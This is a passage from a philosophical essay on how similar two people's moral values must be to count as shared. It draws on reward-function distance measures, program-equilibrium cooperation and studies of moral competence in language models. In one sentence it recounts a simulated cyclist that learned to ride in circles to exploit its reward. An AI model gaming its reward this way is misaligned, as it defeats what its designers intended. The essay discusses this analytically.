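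It is unclear how Yudkowsky's account applies to Iris. If "right" names a question, she answers the same question as Ada and gets the same results. But she might fail his test of whether a fully informed psychopath would take a pill to start caring about others. If Ada thinks Iris ought to take the pill, Iris agrees but still doesn't take it. Ada then has nothing to argue about with Iris, who already agrees with every premise and conclusion, but plenty to argue about with Cal, who computes a different function.

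It may also matter whether other people are like Iris. Suppose everyone on some planet sorted acts into "right" and "wrong" exactly as we do, but nobody ever obeyed, blamed or apologised as a result. They would differ from us only in the practical role of those words, unlike the people who apply moral words to exercise. A translator might reasonably hesitate to call this sorting a morality. Iris may still be able to use "wrong" with its ordinary meaning, because the word has a practical role in the lives of the people around her. Horgan and Timmons require only that people on Moral Twin Earth are normally disposed to act on their moral judgements, which leaves room for a few exceptions.

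## How close must two moral computations be, and for what purpose?

Ada and Iris compute exactly the same function because we invented them that way, but no other two people do, including Bob and Sally. If sharing a morality required a perfect match, nobody would share one, so we need to know how much two people can differ and still share one.

*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* contains two answers. Bob allows for meanings that are similar "up to the third decimal place", a condition on his and Sally's moralities as a whole. He also allows for meanings that are only similar enough to give similar answers "on this particular issue", which is abortion. Suppose Bob counts a hen's death as 0.0001 of a person's death and Sally counts it as 0.0002. To three decimal places, both figures are zero. But if a fire threatens one person and a barn with 7,000 hens, and they can save only one or the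 other, Bob will save the person and Sally will save the hens. They might still think exactly alike about abortion.

### Close to one judge, far from the next

Suppose we call two judges close enough if they disagree on at most 10 of the 50 cases. Ada and Cal qualify, because they disagree on exactly 10. Jill permits an act if it saves at least as many people as it harms. Like Cal, she doesn't care whether the harm is a means. She and Cal also qualify, because they disagree only on the 10 cases where an act saves exactly as many people as it harms. But Jill permits 30 cases, including all 10 that Ada permits, so she and Ada disagree on 20 and don't qualify.

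"Close enough" is therefore not transitive, because small differences can add up, just as Blass and colleagues could turn one algorithm into another by a series of small changes. If people must be close enough to disagree, then, oddly, Ada could disagree with Cal, and Cal with Jill, but Ada and Jill would be talking past each other.

We can avoid the oddity by keeping the distance and dropping the threshold. The distance from Ada to Jill can't exceed the distance from Ada to Cal plus the distance from Cal to Jill, and here it equals that sum. On this view, sharing a subject is a matter of degree, and Ada and Jill share one to a lesser degree than Ada and Cal do.

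### Ordinary cases and extreme ones

Closeness on ordinary cases guarantees nothing about extreme ones. Suppose Ken and Lena both compare headaches with deaths, and score one death as 1:

- Ken thinks that n headaches are as bad as n/1,000,000 of a death.
- Lena thinks that they are as bad as n/(1,000,000 + n) of a death.

| Headaches | Ken's score | Lena's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000999 |
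| 30,000 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.909 |

Ken's and Lena's scores differ by less than 0.001 for up to 30,000 headaches, so they meet Bob's standard for any case that a family or a village is likely to face. But Ken would let one person die to spare ten million people a headache, while Lena would refuse however many headaches it would prevent, because her score never reaches 1.

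Ada and Cal gave identical answers until a new kind of case came up. Ken and Lena face the same kind of case throughout, but their answers diverge as the numbers grow. Nobody could have predicted this from a list of their ordinary verdicts.

### Differences that never affect a choice

Some differences between two people's values don't affect their choices. In the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, a utility function u gives each outcome a number, and a person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. If a second person's utility function is v = au + b, where a is positive, then v's average for any gamble is a times u's average plus b, so the two people rank all gambles alike. Conversely, if two people rank all gambles alike, their utility functions can differ only in this way.

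Two people can rank certain outcomes the same way and still choose differently under risk. Suppose both prefer saving more lives to saving fewer, but one values an outcome by the number of lives saved and the other by the square root of that number. They can either save one life for certain or take a 40% chance of saving four. The certain option is worth 1 to both, so the first person takes the risk, which has an expected value of 1.6 for them, while the second declines it because its expected value for them is 0.8.

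Choices often come in sequences. In machine learning, a reward function R gives a score to each step from a state s to a next state s′, and a policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what one can add to the rewards without changing which policies are best. Their answer uses a potential Φ, which gives every state a number:

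R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each state the person passes through adds its potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no choice can affect. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to be safe unless we know how the world responds to actions. They mention a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because its programmers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away.

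This has a moral counterpart. Suppose one person gives you 10 points for helping a friend move house and none for promising to help. Another gives you 3 points for promising and 7 for turning up, but takes 3 away if you stay at home. Ignoring γ, both give you a total of 10 points if you promise and help, and 0 if you promise and stay at home, so they will never advise you differently. But if you break your promise, the first thinks you have only missed a chance to do good, while the second thinks you have done something bad today.

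### Measuring the distance between values

If two reward functions differ in more than these harmless ways, we can ask how far apart they are. Adam Gleave and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It works in two steps:

1. Convert each reward function to a standard form that removes any potential.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen range of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition.

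To illustrate the second step, we can apply it to verdicts, scoring "permit" as 1 and "forbid" as 0. Over all 50 cases, the correlation between Ada and Cal is 0.61 and the distance is 0.44. Over the side-effect cases alone, the distance is 0. Anyone using EPIC has to choose which cases to compare, and that choice can determine the result.

Joar Skalse and colleagues (2023) developed STARC, a family of measures of the distance between two reward functions that also takes into account how likely each action is to have each result. If two reward functions are close by such a measure, acting on one can't turn out very badly by the standard of the other, but if they are far apart, it sometimes will. STARC gets this guarantee by ignoring how reward is divided among an action's possible results, as long as the average stays the same.

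Philosophers debate that difference under the name of moral luck. Suppose one drunken drive in a hundred kills somebody. One judge gives every drunk driver 1 point of blame, while a second gives 100 points to those who kill and none to the rest. Both assign an average of 1 point to driving drunk, so under STARC they have the same values. They will give the same advice about whether to drive, but disagree about almost every driver afterwards. If safer cars reduce the risk to one in a thousand, the second judge's average falls to 0.1, and their advice may differ too.

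A further tool compares states instead of values. Exact bisimilarity has the drawback that one unmatched response rules it out. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004), Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced it with a distance that meets the condition

d(s, t) = the maximum, over all actions a, of |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γW(s, t, a).

The first part compares the immediate rewards in states s and t. For the second part, we pair off the states that could come next, in proportion to their probabilities, to make the average distance between partners as small as possible. W is that smallest average. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar, and the best results obtainable from two states never differ by more than the distance d between them.

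To apply this to people, we could treat remarks as actions and the strength of approval after each remark as the reward. Suppose an argument persuades Bob with probability 0.50 and Sally with probability 0.51. They are not bisimilar, but they may be very close. Later differences count for less. If two people respond identically to twenty remarks and then differ once, by 1, the distance is only about 0.12 when γ is 0.9. This discounting is reasonable if most arguments are short, but less so if the twenty-first remark is the one that matters.

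| Tool | What it compares | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Utility equivalence | Rankings of gambles | The scale and zero point |
| Potential-based shaping | Best policies | When credit arrives along the way |
| EPIC | Reward functions | Scale, shaping, and anything outside the chosen range |
| STARC | Reward functions in a given world | Scale, shaping, and luck in how actions turn out |
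| Bisimulation metric | States | Internal mechanism, and nearly all of a difference that appears late |

Each of these tools can show that a difference is irrelevant to something, usually to choosing well by one's own standards, but none can show whether it is morally irrelevant. Richardson and colleagues likewise treat sameness of process as a matter of degree, complete when all seven of their features match. Someone still has to decide whether a system that matches on five is close enough, and that depends on what we want to use the answer for.

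### Predicting a neighbour

To predict what a neighbour will object to, you only need to match their verdicts on the cases that are likely to come up. Agreement on actual cases is a good test of this, as long as future cases resemble past ones. If you correctly predict your neighbour's verdict on 59 randomly chosen everyday cases in a row, you can be about 95% confident that you will be wrong on fewer than one in twenty such cases. How the neighbour reaches those verdicts hardly matters. For example, Cal was as predictable as Ada throughout their years on the committee.

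Knowing the neighbour's procedure becomes useful when conditions change. For example, it is easier to predict Ada and Ben late at night if we know which test each of them applies first. But the procedure matters here only as a source of predictions, so a different model that predicted equally well would be just as good.

### Cooperating with someone different

Trust between people may seem to require a closer match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2.

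One argument for cooperating is that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. They should therefore expect either 2 each or 1 each, and so should cooperate. The comparison with students is very close to Yudkowsky's hundred calculators, but the argument requires each player to know that the other reasons in the same way.

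In one version of the game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before deciding. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard showed in the 1980s that players could then secure cooperation with a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another. Moshe Tennenholtz later called this kind of arrangement a program equilibrium.

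The rule requires too much sameness. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the code is enough to make the other copy defect against it. This would be like Bob refusing to keep a bargain with Sally because her neurons were arranged differently from his.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a better program, which they call FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It can't find this out by simulating the other program, because two FairBots would simulate each other for ever. It looks for a mathematical proof instead. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. According to the theorem, if a suitable formal system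 can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first.
2. By the way the programs work, if A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true, and the system can prove this.
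4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different systems of logic. No program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, provided that FairBot's logic proves only truths.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and design PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

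FairBot and PrudentBot follow different rules and treat some other programs differently, yet they cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that other proof-based programs with different rules also cooperate with each other. Two identical programs can still fail to cooperate, as they will if both always defect. Likewise, two people could share exactly the same thoroughly selfish morality and be unable to trust each other. To cooperate, each party must be able to find out what the other will do and must respond to it.

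People can't read each other's code, so they have to judge how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that earlier writers had only informally discussed cooperation between players who are similar but not exact copies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives one way to make this similarity precise. Let b be your estimate of the probability that if you change your strategy, the other player will change theirs in the same way. In the game above, suppose you both plan to cooperate and you consider defecting. The other player also defects with probability b, in which case you get 1, and otherwise you get 3. Your average payoff is 3 − 2b, which is no better than the 2 you get if you both cooperate when b is at least a half.

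So in this game, the players' payoffs determine exactly how similar is "similar enough". If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, b would have to be at least three quarters. But b measures only whether two players would change course together, so Bob and Sally might score highly on keeping agreements and still disagree completely about abortion.

### Giving credit

Moral credit requires attention to reasons, because when we praise someone for doing right, we usually want to know whether they did it because of what made it right. Ada and Ben consider the same two features of an act, so the order of their tests gives us no reason to praise one more than the other. Dietrich and List's two-level scheme, which records what counts as a reason and how much it weighs, seems to have the right level of detail for judging moral credit.

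Dot's case is harder to judge. If she looks up Ada's verdicts because it saves trouble, she deserves little credit for them. But a new doctor who follows an experienced colleague's advice because she badly wants to do right by her patients deserves a good deal of credit, even if she couldn't explain the advice.

The reasons that matter are the ones people act on, which may not be the ones they state. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he wouldn't put it that way. Any comparison of verdicts would count Huck as disagreeing with an abolitionist, because he says that helping Jim is wrong. Iris matches Ada's procedure exactly, but she would get no credit for selling her help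 with the syringe.

Credit also depends on differences that the formal tools discard. The two people who score promises differently are equivalent for choosing what to do, but not for deciding whom to blame. The same is true of the two who judge drunk drivers differently.

### Handing decisions to another judge

Suppose Ada is leaving the committee and has to name a successor, who will face cases she never met. She needs somebody who would agree with her on those cases, so extensional equivalence, or something close to it, is the right target. It doesn't matter to the patients whether the successor counts first or checks for means first. But Ada can't test cases that nobody has thought of, so the successor's procedure matters as evidence of what the verdicts would be. Someone who applies her two tests can judge an act that saves six people, while Dot's table has no entry for it. In giving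 credit, by contrast, the right reasons are part of what we are looking for.

Extreme cases also matter more here than between neighbours, because a powerful search tends to find the options on which two similar sets of values differ most. If Lena asks Ken to compare two medicines for her village, the difference between her values and his won't affect the answer. But if she lets him search every possible health policy for the best one, he may well pick one that prevents ten million headaches but leads to several deaths.

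People are already considering handing decisions to language models, computer programs that learn from very large collections of text. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes the main obstacles to testing for competence:

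- A model may have met the question, along with experts' comments on it, in its training text. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the result the facsimile problem, since the model may imitate the form of moral reasoning with nothing stable behind it.
- Small changes of format can alter the answer. In one case, models gave opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.
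- Morality depends on context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when you are planning a surprise party, though it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent judge responds to the first kind of change and ignores the second.
- Moral standards differ between cultures, so one test may not suit them all.

The first obstacle is essentially the same as in Dot's case, which is why Haas and colleagues recommend asking questions that nobody has asked before. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, does not believe current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

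### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) tries to test reasoning separately from verdicts. For it, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging discussions of 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether a discussion identifies who would be affected. As a check that the criteria didn't favour a particular conclusion, two groups of experts argued for opposite answers to 30 of the dilemmas, and they scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). The language models of 2025 met about four fifths of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those for explaining how conflicting considerations fit together.

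That result may reflect the criteria more than the models. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) gave the models the experts' own task of writing criteria. The criteria written by the three leading models they tested covered 84% to 89% of the points in the experts' lists. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were more specific than the instructions allowed. After they had two language models rewrite these, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

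But very small models did nearly as well as large ones after the rewriting, so the easier test may no longer distinguish good reasoning from a familiar list of considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

Another method is to add something irrelevant and see whether the answer changes. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) placed short stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant stories made one small model over 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the better action, even when the right choice was clear. The stories often had no significant effect on GPT-4.1, the largest model tested. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues,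 2026) used the same stories, along with irrelevant details and unrelated conversations, on eight more recent models. Each model had to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. The distractions often changed the length of the lists but not their content. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical, lists for the same case with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases.

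So the instability that Shaw and colleagues found seems to be largely a weakness of small models, although a model that names the right features may not act on them. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could also pass their test by giving the same vague list every time. A successor needs to change its verdict when something relevant changes, as well as ignore what is irrelevant.

Researchers can also look inside the models. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studied 14 fairly small models using pairs of phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. The researchers identified the parts of each model that change its moral verdict, then tested whether the same parts also affect verdicts about etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence. These parts influenced the other verdicts about as much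 as the moral ones. Disabling them removed 37 to 39% of the models' ability to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct in an independent set of scenarios, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts removed only 1 to 3%.

These models make moral judgements mostly with general machinery for evaluating things. Humans may too, since psychologists disagree about whether human moral judgement has machinery of its own. When Liga and colleagues asked what kind of standard was at stake, the models usually gave the same answer as human raters, but this information had only a small effect on their moral verdicts. Anyone deciding whether to hand a decision to such a model therefore has reason to test it on cases where good manners or self-interest conflict with morality.

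### Does this leave any fact about shared morality?

Bob and Sally asked whether they share a morality, and they might find the answer unsatisfying. Their moralities are similar enough for them to live next door to each other and keep a bargain, but perhaps not for them to run each other's hospitals. If the answer changes with the purpose, Chappell could say he was right to suspect that there is no fact about what they share.

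But a purpose determines which question we are asking, not what the answer is. Two towns can be ten miles apart by air and thirty by road, and both distances are facts. Similarly, Ada and Cal disagree on 10 of the 50 cases, and the programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma either cooperate or don't, whatever our purpose in comparing them. Computer scientists still prove theorems about algorithms, even if, as Blass and colleagues think, an all-purpose notion of "the same algorithm" is unattainable.

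This reply works less well for truth. Whether abortion is wrong can't depend on whether the person asking wants to predict a neighbour or appoint a successor. Yudkowsky's account avoids that absurdity because the truth of Bob's claim depends on his own computation, not on how it compares with Sally's. The comparison matters only for deciding whether Sally contradicts him, and the second half of Bob's sentence may be enough to settle that. If their computations, correctly worked out, would give the same answer about abortion, then at least one of Bob and Sally is mistaken about it, however much their computations differ about hens.

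Someone like Chappell, who thinks moral claims are subject to standards shared by all fully reasonable agents, will still want more than this. People can also choose a purpose dishonestly. A politician who says he shares his voters' values may mean only that he agrees with them about theft and murder, when they need to know how he would decide the cases nobody has asked him about.
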